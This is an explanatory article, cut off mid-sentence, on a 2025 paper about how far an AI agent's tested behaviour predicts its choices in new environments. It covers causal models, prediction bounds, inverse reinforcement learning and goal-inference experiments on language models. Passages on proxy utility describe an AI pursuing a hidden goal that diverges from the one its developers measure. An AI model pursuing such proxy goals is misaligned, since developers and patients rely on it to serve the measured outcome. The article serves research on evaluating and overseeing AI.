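# The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour, by Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025)

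## What does the paper ask, and what does it assume about an agent?

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), is a theoretical paper on how well an observer can predict what an agent will do in an environment where it has not been observed. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some result, such as a person, an animal, a firm or an AI system. Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt work at Google DeepMind and have AI systems in mind. A developer can test an AI system extensively in one environment, but must then decide whether to release it into another that differs in ways the tests did not cover. The authors ask what the developer can justifiably conclude from the test results alone.

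Bellot and colleagues conclude that an agent's past behaviour partly determines what it will do in a new environment, because it may rule out some actions and leave others open. They posted their work as a preprint in June 2025 and published it in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July. The paper consists of proofs and small worked examples, with no experiments on trained systems.

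### Beliefs as a tool of prediction

People predict what others will do by attributing beliefs and goals to them, without knowing what is happening in their brains. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance and set out its steps in *True Believers* (1981). You treat the thing you want to predict as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. Then you predict that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes. The procedure works, at least a little, on clams and chess computers as well as on people, and Dennett held that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively this way is a believer in the full sense.

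Bellot and colleagues describe an agent as behaving as if it held certain beliefs, and make no claim about what goes on inside it. Their example is a bear that hibernates as if it believed that low temperatures cause food to run short. This description helps us predict what the bear will do in future winters, since a bear acting on that belief should hibernate less as the climate warms. But the bear's past behaviour also fits the belief that short days cause the shortage, because short days and cold have always come together. A bear acting on that belief would still hibernate through a warm January, but we couldn't distinguish it from the first bear by watching more winters in which short days and cold coincide.

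Dennett noticed something similar in chess. The intentional stance seldom identifies an opponent's next move, but it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. Dennett also granted that two rival interpretations of one individual might predict about equally well, though he thought radical cases were practically negligible for creatures as complex as humans. They look less negligible when the surroundings change, because two interpretations that have predicted equally well so far can then give different predictions.

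### One record, two world models

Bellot, Richens and Everitt represent beliefs like the bear's with a structural causal model, a formalism championed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has a list of observed variables, a list of hidden variables with a probability for each of their values, and an equation for each observed variable that determines its value from some of the other variables. No variable may depend on itself, even indirectly, so the model excludes feedback. The intervention do(Z=1) replaces the equation for Z with the constant 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. A shift is any change in how some variables are determined, and an intervention is the simplest kind.

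The paper's running example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 (the decision D) for patients with some disease. Z is a yes-or-no fact about the patient's blood pressure, and Y is the health outcome, with 1 for success. A hidden variable U affects both Z and Y. It represents everything else about the patient, such as fitness and attitude to health, as one of five equally common types.

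| Patient type (hidden) | Z under treatment 0 | Y under treatment 0 | Z under treatment 1 | Y under treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The observer sees only frequencies, never the types. Under treatment 1, for instance, 40% of patients have Z=1 and do well, 20% have Z=0 and do well, and 40% have Z=0 and do badly. Overall, treatment 1 succeeds in 60% of patients and treatment 0 in 40%, so an AI that has learned these numbers will prescribe treatment 1.

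Now suppose a hospital wants to use the system on patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The hospital can't reliably predict their outcomes from patients whose Z was naturally 1, because U is a hidden common cause of Z and Y, so the two groups differ. Among the patients whose Z was naturally 1, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time, which makes treatment 1 look even better than before. But nobody has observed types 2, 3 and 5, who make up three fifths of the population, with Z=1.

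A structural causal model has to cover those cases all the same, since its equation for Y needs an entry for every combination of type, treatment and Z. Half of those combinations occur in the observed environment and half never do. Bellot and colleagues construct two models, call them A and B, that both reproduce the table above line by line and fill in the unused entries differently. With Z forced to 1, the outcomes Y are these:

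| Patient type | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of success | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Types 1 and 4 must be the same in both models because the drug changes nothing for them. The models can differ on the other types, and this is enough to reverse the decision. An AI that acts on Model A will prescribe treatment 1, expecting a success rate of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for treatment 0. An AI that acts on Model B will prescribe treatment 0, expecting a success rate of 0.8, compared with 0.4 for treatment 1.

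In the paper's example, Model A is also the correct model of the patients, which makes the example more worrying than if it only showed that the AI is hard to predict. An AI acting on Model B would make no mistakes in testing. With the new patients, it would then choose treatment 0, expecting it to work for four in five, but it would work for only one in five.

More records of the same kind would not help, because the frequencies here are already exact and the paper's guarantees all assume unlimited data. The problem is that the observer has no records of cases in which somebody forced Z. The causal hierarchy theorem of Elias Bareinboim and colleagues shows that data gathered without an intervention do not, in general, determine the intervention's effects.

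### What the observer takes for granted

Without further assumptions, the record would not support any prediction. Bellot and colleagues first assume that the agent maximises expected utility. The utility Y lies between 0 and 1. The agent receives a context c, meaning all the information it has when it decides, and follows the policy (a rule, possibly random, from contexts to decisions) with the highest average Y according to its world model. "World model" means the structural causal model that accounts for the agent's choices, however the agent works internally. Under this assumption, an observer who knew what utility the agent expects from each decision would know what it will do. When they apply the assumption to a new environment, they also suppose that the agent takes the change into account. Otherwise, for example, a medical AI that did not know about the second drug would keep prescribing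 treatment 1.

The paper cites two theorems to justify crediting an AI system with a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that performs well under a sufficiently large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, proved that a decision maker's preferences over interventions satisfy five axioms exactly when they can be represented as maximising expected utility for some causal model, probability and utility.

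The theorems support different conclusions. Halpern and Piermont's is an "as if" result in Dennett's spirit, and a model can fit someone's preferences without being true of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of such results with a policy that picks actions at random. One may be able to assign this policy a world model and a utility, even though producing it requires no knowledge. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns the real environment, and its error shrinks as the agent approaches the best possible performance. Their proof left out tasks in which the agent's decision affects the utility by changing the environment, but Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since covered these in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

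Bellot and colleagues give a third reason on their conference poster, taken from Richens, Abel and colleagues: an agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict how its environment moves from one state to the next. This is less than a causal model because, as Richens and colleagues point out, such an agent need not know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

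These results are hard to use for interpreting a particular agent. To reconstruct the causal model, Richens and Everitt need the agent's policies under interventions on all the environment's variables, and Halpern and Piermont need its preferences over interventions of every sort. (Even then, the model may not be unique if the decision maker is indifferent between different outcomes.) For the medical AI, such a detailed record would include what it prescribes once Z is fixed at 1, which is what the observer wants to find out. So the theorems give reason to think that a capable agent's choices are based on some causal model, but an observer with an ordinary test record can't use them to identify which one.

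Grounding is the assumption that ties the agent's beliefs to something the observer can measure. An agent is grounded when its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the effects that really follow in the observed environment:

$$\widehat{P}_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d.$$

Here V stands for all the observed variables, P for the real probabilities and the hat for the agent's beliefs. If the agent is grounded, each frequency in the record is also the probability the agent assigns. The assumption resembles Dennett's rule that one should attribute to a system all the relevant truths its experience has made available. It doesn't constrain what the agent believes about the effects of forcing Z, so an AI acting on Model A and one acting on Model B are both grounded.

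Bellot, Richens and Everitt think grounding may be a reasonable assumption for a system that learned by reinforcement, that is, by trial, error and reward, in the observed environment. But grounding requires more than good performance. A medical AI that knew only the two overall success rates, 60% and 40%, would prescribe correctly in that environment without holding any beliefs about blood pressure. Richens and colleagues proved a related result: an agent can be optimal at goals one step ahead without having learned its environment's dynamics. Competence at one-off decisions is therefore weak evidence that an agent is grounded in the full sense.

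The observer must also see the utility Y that the agent is maximising. Otherwise the observer would know what happened to the patients but not how much the agent valued those outcomes. This assumption fails for systems that pursue a proxy utility instead of Y, and they need separate treatment.

Last, the paper assumes that every decision has occurred in every context. If an AI always prescribed treatment 1, the observer couldn't learn from its record what treatment 0 does. When the assumption holds, the observer can work out the effect of each decision from the record, because the agent's choice depends only on the context, which the observer also sees. Among patients who looked the same to the AI, treatment was as good as randomly assigned. Requiring every decision to occur is slightly at odds with assuming that the agent maximises, since a maximiser has no reason to prescribe the worse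 treatment. Bellot and colleagues reply that an AI might explore for some time before it settles on what to do.

"Behaviour" in the title therefore includes the contexts in which the agent made its decisions and the utilities that followed, as well as the decisions themselves. Nearly all the information is in the outcomes. Given grounding, an observer who knows the outcomes can calculate what the agent would choose in the observed environment, so watching it choose only provides a check on the assumptions. A randomised trial of the two treatments, with no AI involved, would yield the same frequencies and hence the same predictions. Someone who had only a list of the AI's prescriptions, and didn't know how the patients fared, would have much less information than the observer in the theorems.

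### Weak and strong predictability

Under these assumptions the observer considers every world model that fits the record. The authors call such models valid. The quantity of interest is the preference gap between two decisions d and d*, the difference in expected utility as the agent sees it in the new environment:

$$\Delta_{d>d^*} = \mathbb{E}_{\widehat{M}}[\,Y \mid do(\sigma, d), c\,] - \mathbb{E}_{\widehat{M}}[\,Y \mid do(\sigma, d^*), c\,]$$

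Here σ is the shift and $\widehat{M}$ is the agent's world model. The gap lies between −1 and 1, and the agent prefers d when the gap is positive.

An agent is weakly predictable, under a given shift and in a given context, if the observer can rule out at least one of its decisions. To rule out a decision d*, the observer has to find a rival d such that the gap is above zero in every valid model. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all its decisions but one. An agent with twenty possible actions could be weakly predictable and still very hard to foresee, because the observer might rule out only one of them. But that may be all a developer needs to know if the excluded action is the dangerous one.

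The two notions coincide when there are only two decisions. For the medical AI, the gap between treatment 1 and treatment 0 is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 under Model A and 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 under Model B. Both models are valid but their gaps have opposite signs, so the observer can't rule out either treatment once the second drug is introduced.

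## When can past behaviour rule out an action in a new environment?

Two valid models that disagree are enough to show that the observer can't predict the medical AI, but showing that an agent is predictable would mean checking infinitely many valid models. Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues replaces this check with a calculation on the observed frequencies. It covers shifts in which someone forces a variable Z to a value z. The observer can exclude an action exactly when the frequencies satisfy the theorem's condition. Otherwise, some valid model makes that action at least as good as any other.

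### Cases that carry over and cases that don't

In the first case, the agent receives no context. The observer wants to know what utility the agent expects from a decision d when Z is fixed at z.

In some of the recorded cases, Z already had the value z. Forcing Z to z changes nothing in these cases, so their outcomes are the same in the new environment. Such cases make up a share $P_d(z)$ of the total and have an average utility of $\mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Y\mid z]$. Because the agent is grounded, it agrees with the observer about both numbers.

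In the remaining cases, a share of $1-P_d(z)$, Z had some other value. The record contains nothing about how these would have turned out with Z at z, so a valid model may put their average utility anywhere from 0 to 1. Adding the two parts gives a range for the expected utility of d:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Y\mid z]\,P_d(z)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\widehat{M}}[Y\mid do(z),d]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Y\mid z]\,P_d(z)+1-P_d(z)$$

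James Robins and Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind around 1990 to estimate the effects of treatments from imperfect data.

For the medical AI, 40% of patients had Z=1 under either treatment. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. If Z is forced to 1, the expected success of treatment 1 therefore lies between 0.4 and 1, and that of treatment 0 between 0.2 and 0.8. Treatment 1's expected success minus treatment 0's is smallest when treatment 1 is at the bottom of its range and treatment 0 at the top, which gives 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. It is largest in the opposite case, at 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Past behaviour narrows the range of possible differences, but the range still includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

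The lower limit of −0.4 can't be raised, because Model B, one of the two rival models of the patients, has exactly that gap. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bound is tight in general by constructing a model that reaches it. In their model, the equation for Y depends on whether Z has the value it would have had if nobody had interfered. In the observed environment it always does, and the equation returns the outcomes in the record. If Z has a different value, somebody must have forced it, and the equation returns 0 for treatment 1 and 1 for treatment 0. More data from the observed environment can't count against this model, because it returns these fixed outcomes only when Z has been changed, which never happens there.

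The observer has made no assumption that excludes an agent with this belief, though such an agent would be rather strange. Every valid model counts equally in the bounds, however contrived, which Bellot and colleagues acknowledge as a possible limitation.

### Adding a context

The calculation changes when the agent sees a context c before it decides, because forcing Z can change which cases have that context. Suppose the medical AI sees each patient's heart rate, and blood pressure influences heart rate. A drug that holds blood pressure at a set level may change some patients' heart rates, and therefore the context the AI sees for them.

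Patients who already had Z=z stay where they are. Those among them with context c, a share $P_d(c,z)$ of all patients, keep both their context and their outcome. The others, who had a different value of Z, might now turn up in any context with any outcome. The worst possibility for decision d is that they all turn up in context c and all have utility 0. The best possibility for a rival decision d* is that they all turn up there and have utility 1. Averaging over everyone who might then be in context c gives the full condition of Theorem 1. Write $a_d$ for the share $P_d(c,z)$, $u_d$ for the average utility of those patients, and $m_d$ for the share $1-P_d(z)$ whose Z was different. The observer can exclude d* if and only if, for some other decision d,

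$$\frac{a_d\,u_d}{a_d+m_d}\;>\;\frac{a_{d^*}\,u_{d^*}+m_{d^*}}{a_{d^*}+m_{d^*}}.$$

The first fraction is the lowest utility the agent could assign to d, and the second is the highest it could assign to d*.

The formula becomes much simpler when the decision affects neither Z nor the context, as in the medical example, where each patient has the same Z under both treatments. The two denominators are then equal, and the condition reduces to

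$$P(c,z)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Y\mid c,z]-\mathbb{E}_{P_{d^*}}[Y\mid c,z]\bigr)\;>\;1-P(z).$$

The left side of the inequality is the observed advantage of d over d*, weighted by how often the observer has seen the relevant cases. The right side is the share of cases that had a different value of Z. The observer can rule out d* exactly when the left side is larger.

### How common the forced value has to be

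Suppose we leave out the context but keep the medical AI's success rates for patients with Z=1, which are 1 for treatment 1 and 0.5 for treatment 0. If a proportion p of patients in the record had Z=1, the lowest possible gap between treatments 1 and 0 is 0.5p − (1 − p), or 1.5p − 1. This is −0.4 at p = 0.4, the paper's own figure, zero at p = 2/3, and 0.2 at p = 0.8. So if four in five patients in the record had Z=1, the observer could be certain that the AI would not choose treatment 0 for patients on the second drug.

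Bellot and colleagues say only that the condition is easier to satisfy if the forced value was likely in the observed environment. The theorem also implies a definite threshold, which they don't state. The difference in success rates can never exceed 1, and P(c,z) can never exceed P(z), so the condition requires P(z) to be greater than 1 − P(z). A value of Z that occurred in half the cases or fewer therefore never lets the observer exclude anything, even if one action always succeeded there and the other always failed. (If the decision does affect Z, the frequencies of z under the two decisions have to add up to more than 1.)

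Smaller differences between the actions call for more familiar conditions. Without a context, the forced value must have occurred in more than 1/(1 + δ) of the cases, where δ is the difference in success rates:

| Observed difference in success when Z=z | Z must have equalled z in more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of cases |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 95% |

The requirement is stricter when the AI sees a context, such as a feature that one patient in ten has, whatever their value of Z. With success rates of 1 and 0.5, Z=1 must now have occurred in more than 95% of cases instead of 67%, because patients from the unobserved group might acquire the feature when somebody forces Z and outweigh the few whom the observer knows about. An observer who knew from a source other than the record that Z can't influence the feature, for instance because the feature is age, could apply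 the simple calculation within the age group, where the requirement would be 67% again.

With more than two actions, the observer can often exclude some without being able to predict which of the others the agent will take. For example, three treatments might have success rates of 1, 0.9 and 0.5 among patients with Z=1, who make up 80% of the record. Once Z is forced to 1, the expected success rates lie between 0.8 and 1 for the first treatment, between 0.72 and 0.92 for the second, and between 0.4 and 0.6 for the third. The observer can exclude the third treatment because its highest possible rate is below the first's lowest. The ranges of the first and second overlap, so the agent might choose either, which makes it weakly but not strongly predictable.

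### Is this a limit on knowing the agent or the environment?

An obvious objection to presenting these results as limits on predicting agents is that the calculation is ordinary causal inference about the patients. Given grounding, the agent's choices add no information to the outcome data, and every quantity in Theorem 1 describes how outcomes depend on decisions.

The real environment is itself one of the valid models, since it generated the record. So if the observer can rule out an action, that action really is worse than some alternative in the new environment. An observer can therefore sometimes use Theorem 1 to show that a grounded agent will avoid a bad action, but never to show that it will choose one.

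The objection is right about the calculation, but the observer is uncertain about which model the agent holds. Bellot and colleagues write of the medical AI that we don't know which of the valid models it has internalised. Suppose the hospital tests both treatments on patients taking the second drug, and the results match Model A. The hospital now knows the effects of the treatments, but the AI learned its model before the trial and may still be acting on Model B. To remove this uncertainty, the hospital would have to train the AI on the new results or watch what it prescribes under the new conditions.

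Watching the agent would help because the choices it makes outside the environment where grounding holds carry information about its beliefs. If the AI prescribed treatment 0 even once to a patient on the second drug, that would show it isn't acting on Model A. The theorems don't use such evidence because they concern predictions made before anyone has seen the agent act in the new environment.

### Records from several environments

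An observer may have records from more than one environment. Theorem 2 covers the case in which the new environment forces several variables at once and earlier experiments have forced some of them. The agent must be grounded in each of the earlier environments. For each record, the observer calculates the range of expected utility for every decision as before, except that only the variables not yet forced can leave a case unobserved. The observer then combines the most informative limits:

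$$\Delta_{d>d^*}\;\ge\;\max_i L_i(d)\;-\;\min_j U_j(d^*)$$

Here $L_i(d)$ is the lowest expected utility of d compatible with record i, and $U_j(d^*)$ is the highest expected utility of d* compatible with record j. The two limits can come from different records.

For example, suppose the new environment fixes both blood pressure (Z=1) and diet (W=1). In the original environment, 80% of patients have Z=1 and 50% have W=1, independently of each other, so 40% have both. Among those who have both, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. From this record alone, the gap in favour of treatment 1 could be as low as −0.4. A second record comes from a clinic that puts all its patients on the diet, so 80% of them have both values. If the success rates among these patients are the same, adding this record raises the lowest possible gap to 0.2. Because that is above zero, the observer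 can exclude treatment 0, even though neither record comes from an environment where blood pressure was fixed.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an extra record of this kind never makes the bound worse. They state Theorem 2 as a necessary and sufficient condition that holds for any number of environments, but their printed proof establishes the bound's tightness only for two.

With three environments, the lower limit need not be tight. In the same example, suppose there is a third record, from a clinic that fixes blood pressure and leaves diet alone, in which 50% of patients have both values. The formula still gives 0.2, because it uses only the best single record for each treatment. But the patients with both values in the second record (80%) and those with both in the third (50%) overlap only in the patients who have both without any intervention, who make up 40% in the original record.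 Together the records therefore cover 80 + 50 − 40 = 90% of patients, and the gap must be at least 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35. With other numbers, this difference can decide whether the observer can exclude an action. If each value occurred in half the patients and treatment 0 always failed in those with both, the formula would give a lower limit of 0, while counting patients in this way would give 0.5. So with three or more environments, an action that meets the condition in Theorem 2 can safely be excluded, but failing the condition doesn't prove that the agent could take the action.

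### When nobody knows what the shift does

So far the observer has known exactly what the shift does to Z. In practice a developer may know only that Z will change somehow, for example that blood pressure varies for other reasons among patients at another hospital. The developer can tell the AI this, but the AI has to fill in the details itself. Theorem 3 states that in this situation the observer can't rule out any action in any context. The gap between any two actions can be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the record contains.

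A shift could give every individual the value of Z under which they have never been observed. In the medical example, patients of types 1 and 4, who always had Z=1, would have Z=0, and types 2, 3 and 5 would have Z=1. The record would then not apply to any patient. In a valid model, treatment 1 could fail and treatment 0 succeed for every patient, or the reverse.

A shift like this has to track each patient's hidden type. Bellot and colleagues allow this in their proof for two-valued Z and Y by letting the new mechanism for Z depend on the hidden causes of Y. Not every real shift would track hidden types this way. If both the observer and the AI knew that a lottery would assign Z, the record would imply that the medical AI's gap between treatments 1 and 0 could not fall below −0.4, whatever the odds. But the observer still couldn't rule out either treatment without knowing the odds, because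 the lottery might give everyone whichever value of Z used to be rarer, and fixing Z at a value seen in half the cases or fewer never lets the observer rule out a treatment.

Theorem 4 shows how a little information about the new environment helps. It assumes that Z is part of the context, so that the AI sees it, and that both the observer and the AI know how common each context will be after the shift. Hospitals often have such figures, since they can describe a population's age or blood pressure long before they know how it responds to a treatment. Let $P_{\sigma}(c)$ be the new frequency of context c. For a utility that is either success or failure, let $S_{d^*}$ be the share of all recorded cases that had context c and succeeded under d*, and $F_d$ the share that had context c and failed under d. The bound is then

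$$\Delta_{d>d^*}\;\ge\;1-\frac{2\,(1-P_d(z))+F_d+S_{d^*}}{P_{\sigma}(c)}.$$

This version is from the preprint's appendix, with its terms regrouped. The main text gives two of those terms the opposite signs, which would put the medical AI's gap as low as −1.44, although no gap can be below −1. The appendix version reproduces the paper's own example.

In that example, the AI learned mostly from young patients, 40% of whom had high blood pressure (Z=1), and a hospital wants to use it on older patients, 90% of whom do. Treatment 1 never failed in the 40% on record with Z=1, but it might fail in all of the other 60%, whom nobody has observed with Z=1. Even then, it would succeed in at least 90 − 60 = 30 of every 90 older patients with Z=1. Treatment 0 succeeded in 20% of all patients on record and might succeed in the unobserved 60% as well, so it would succeed in at most 80 of every 90. For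 patients with Z=1, the gap between treatments 1 and 0 is therefore at least 30/90 − 80/90, or about −0.55. The same calculation with the treatments swapped gives a lower bound of −1.

The observer still can't rule out either treatment, though −0.55 improves on the −1 of Theorem 3. The other limit is −1, which the formula reaches by allowing treatment 1 to succeed in 100 of every 90 patients, which is impossible. Capping the success rate at 100% raises this limit to about −0.89, so the bound isn't tight, as Bellot and colleagues acknowledge.

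With more favourable numbers, Theorem 4 does rule out actions. If 80% of the original patients had Z=1, with success rates of 1 and 0.5 as before, and the proportion rose to 90%, the gap would be at least 0.11 and the observer could rule out treatment 0 for patients with Z=1. If the proportion stayed at 80%, the lower bound on the gap would be zero and treatment 0 would remain possible, because the patients with Z=1 at the new hospital might differ in other ways from those at the old one.

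## Can behaviour reveal an agent's goals, or what it believes about harm and fairness?

All the bounds so far assume the agent's utility Y is observed, so they don't show how to infer a goal from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues consider unknown goals only in a short discussion of proxy utility, based on one example.

### When the agent pursues a proxy

A proxy utility Y* is a quantity that the agent actually pursues but the observer never sees. It is correlated with Y, which the observer does see, but distinct from it. During training, the medical AI might have formed its own assessment of how a patient's disease is progressing, and it would then try to improve that assessment instead of Y, the test result its developers measure.

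If the observer assumes no link between Y and Y*, the preference gap can be anything from −1 to 1. Bellot and colleagues therefore assume that when the test result is good, Y* is good too with a probability of at least α, for every treatment and every value of Z:

$$P_d(Y^*=1\mid Y=1,\,Z=z)\;\ge\;\alpha$$

The calculation is then the same as for Theorem 1, with Y* in place of Y. The 60% of patients without Z=1 might again have any value of Y*. Under treatment 1, 40% of patients have both Z=1 and a good test result, so at least 0.4α of all patients have Z=1 and Y*=1. Under treatment 0, everyone with Z=1 might have Y*=1, because the assumption doesn't cover patients with bad test results. The gap between treatments 1 and 0 is therefore at least 0.4α − 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.4α − 1. With α = 0.9 this is −0.64, compared with −0.4 when the observer can see the agent's utility. With the treatments swapped,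 the bound is −0.82 instead of −0.8.

A bound of this form can never exclude a decision, because it is a probability minus 1 and so can't be above zero. A better calculation from the same assumption wouldn't help, because a proxy that equals 1 for every patient satisfies the assumption even when α is 1, and an AI with that goal would be indifferent between the two treatments.

To exclude anything, the observer also has to assume that Y* is usually bad when the test result is bad. Bellot and colleagues don't work out this case, but the calculation is a short extension of theirs. Suppose that Y* is good in at most 10% of cases with a bad test result, and keep α at 0.9. Suppose also that 80% of patients in the record had Z=1, with success rates of 1 for treatment 1 and 0.5 for treatment 0. Under treatment 1, at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of all patients have Z=1 and Y*=1. Under treatment 0, the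 figure is at most 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44. The 20% of patients nobody has observed with Z=1 might all favour treatment 0, so

$$\Delta_{1>0}\;\ge\;0.72-0.44-0.2\;=\;0.08.$$

The observer can now exclude treatment 0 without knowing exactly what the AI is pursuing. If the AI were pursuing Y itself, the bound would be 0.2. More generally, if Y* may disagree with the test result in a proportion ε of good results and the same proportion of bad ones, the bound is 0.2 − 1.2ε, which is above zero when ε is less than 1/6.

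Neither assumption specifies how Y and Y* are related in the new environment. Bellot and colleagues point out that the observer doesn't need to know this, since the bounds allow for the worst case. The observer does need figures for the original environment, and these are hard to justify when nobody can see Y*. Bellot and colleagues argue that an agent that scored well on Y in training probably pursues something related to it. But an AI whose only goal is to prescribe treatment 1 would also perform perfectly in the original environment, where treatment 1 is better. Its Y* would be 0 for every patient who recovered under treatment 0, so α would be zero for that treatment.

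### Working back from choices to goals

When the goal is hidden, the agent's choices do add information about it. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to use this information. It searches for a reward (which plays the role of utility) that would explain the agent's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible.

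Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and there are many. They always include a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal for it, just as every treatment is optimal for an AI whose proxy always equals 1. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones, but the behaviour fits the rejected rewards equally well. So the reward remains unknown even if the observer understands the environment and is certain that the agent acts optimally.

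More data of the same kind may not help. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with infinite data, for sources such as expert demonstrations and comparisons between sequences of actions, and asked when it matters. Doubling every reward, for example, never changes which policy is best, so predicting an agent doesn't require knowing the scale. Other ambiguities are harmful because two reward functions can have the same best policy in one environment and different best policies in another.

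Observing the agent in more than one environment can help reveal its goals. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that an observer can recover an agent's reward, up to a constant, by watching it pursue that reward in sufficiently different environments. Their result applies to agents that choose randomly but favour better actions, and the observer has to know how the agent turns rewards into choices.

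Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't deduce both an agent's preferences and its degree of rationality from its policy alone, even by preferring the simplest explanation. For example, an agent that perfectly maximises some reward behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimises the negative of that reward.

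The same kind of problem arises with ordinary motives, so it matters even if an agent that always does what it considers worst seems too absurd to worry about. Alice is playing the last round of a poker hand against Bob. She has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds the exact two cards that give him a straight flush. Bob has raised confidently, and Alice can only call or fold. She may want to win money, or to keep Bob in a good mood because she hopes to go home with him.

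| What Alice wants | She thinks Bob has the weaker hand | She thinks Bob has the straight flush |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | Call | Fold |
| To let Bob win | Fold | Call |

If Alice calls, an observer can rule out two of the four combinations but still can't tell what she wants or what she believes. Her earlier hands may not reveal either, because a player who wants Bob to enjoy his final victory might play hard until then. Alice also has good reasons not to answer honestly if someone asks.

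If Alice's beliefs were grounded, meaning that they matched the real odds, she would know that a straight flush was very unlikely, and calling would suggest that she wanted the money. But grounding ties her beliefs to the real odds only in the environment where the observer has a record. In a new environment, an unexpected choice could again come from either an unexpected goal or an unexpected belief.

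Bellot and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their main theorems, where only the world model is unknown. Their aim is also more modest than that of most work on inverse reinforcement learning, because they ask which actions remain possible without trying to identify the model behind them.

### Inferring the rewards of language models

Researchers have recently applied these methods to large language models. An early example, *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), used inverse reinforcement learning to look for the implicit rewards behind a model's outputs.

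*IR³* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of training that rewards the responses people prefer. The method assumes that training made each response more or less likely according to the exponential of its reward. The reward R of a response τ to a prompt x is then

$$R(x,\tau)=\log\frac{\pi_E(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau\mid x)}+\log Z(x)$$

where π₀ gives the probabilities before training, π_E gives them afterwards, and Z(x) is a number that depends only on the prompt (and has nothing to do with the Z of the medical example). To estimate R, the method mixes one response from the trained model with several from the original and trains a separate network to pick out the first. *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can lead to the same policy. The formula shows one reason: adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes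 nothing about how the model responds.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) handles the ambiguity by keeping a probability distribution over possible rewards and tracking how it narrows with evidence. It then tests the inferred reward by using it to fine-tune a model. A distribution is more informative than Bellot and colleagues' bounds, which don't rank the valid models by probability. But the distribution depends partly on the auditor's starting probabilities, because observing behaviour can't change the relative odds of two rewards that predict the same behaviour.

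Navigation experiments illustrate this ambiguity. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to navigate grids drawn in text. In some grids it had to fetch a key to open a door that blocked its path. It always reached the goal, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. From these runs alone, nobody could tell whether the model valued the key only as a means of opening the door.

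When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. It may have been attracted to keys, wrongly believed it needed one, or carried out its plan badly. Arghal and colleagues cite Bellot, Richens and Everitt on the limits of inferring goals from behaviour. They grant that experiments could in principle identify a goal if the agent maximised utility perfectly and generalised perfectly to new environments, and the observer could see everything and design the environments. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

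Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to separate the possible explanations by looking inside the same model. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate what the model represented about its position, the key and the door. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much the model valued each situation. The inferred values correctly predicted 45.2% of new moves when the model had reasoned first and 29.2% when it had to answer immediately. Guessing at random among the four directions would be right 25% of the time.

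In three of the failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it, so at least some mistakes don't come from missing information. They say that their measurements can't identify the cause of each failure. The method also assumes a particular rule for turning values into moves, so its poor predictions might mean that the rule is wrong.

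### What the agent believes about fairness

A structural causal model also implies what would have happened to particular people if things had been different. Bellot and colleagues use such counterfactuals to define an agent's beliefs about fairness and harm. They suggest that AI systems with such beliefs could conceivably be morally accountable for the unfairness and harm they cause.

Their definition of fairness adapts a 2017 proposal by Matt Kusner and colleagues. Z is now a protected attribute, such as sex or race, and divides people into groups z₀ and z₁. Consider the members of z₀ who are in context c and receive decision d. The counterfactual fairness gap is how much better the agent thinks these same people would have fared, with the same decision, if they had belonged to z₁:

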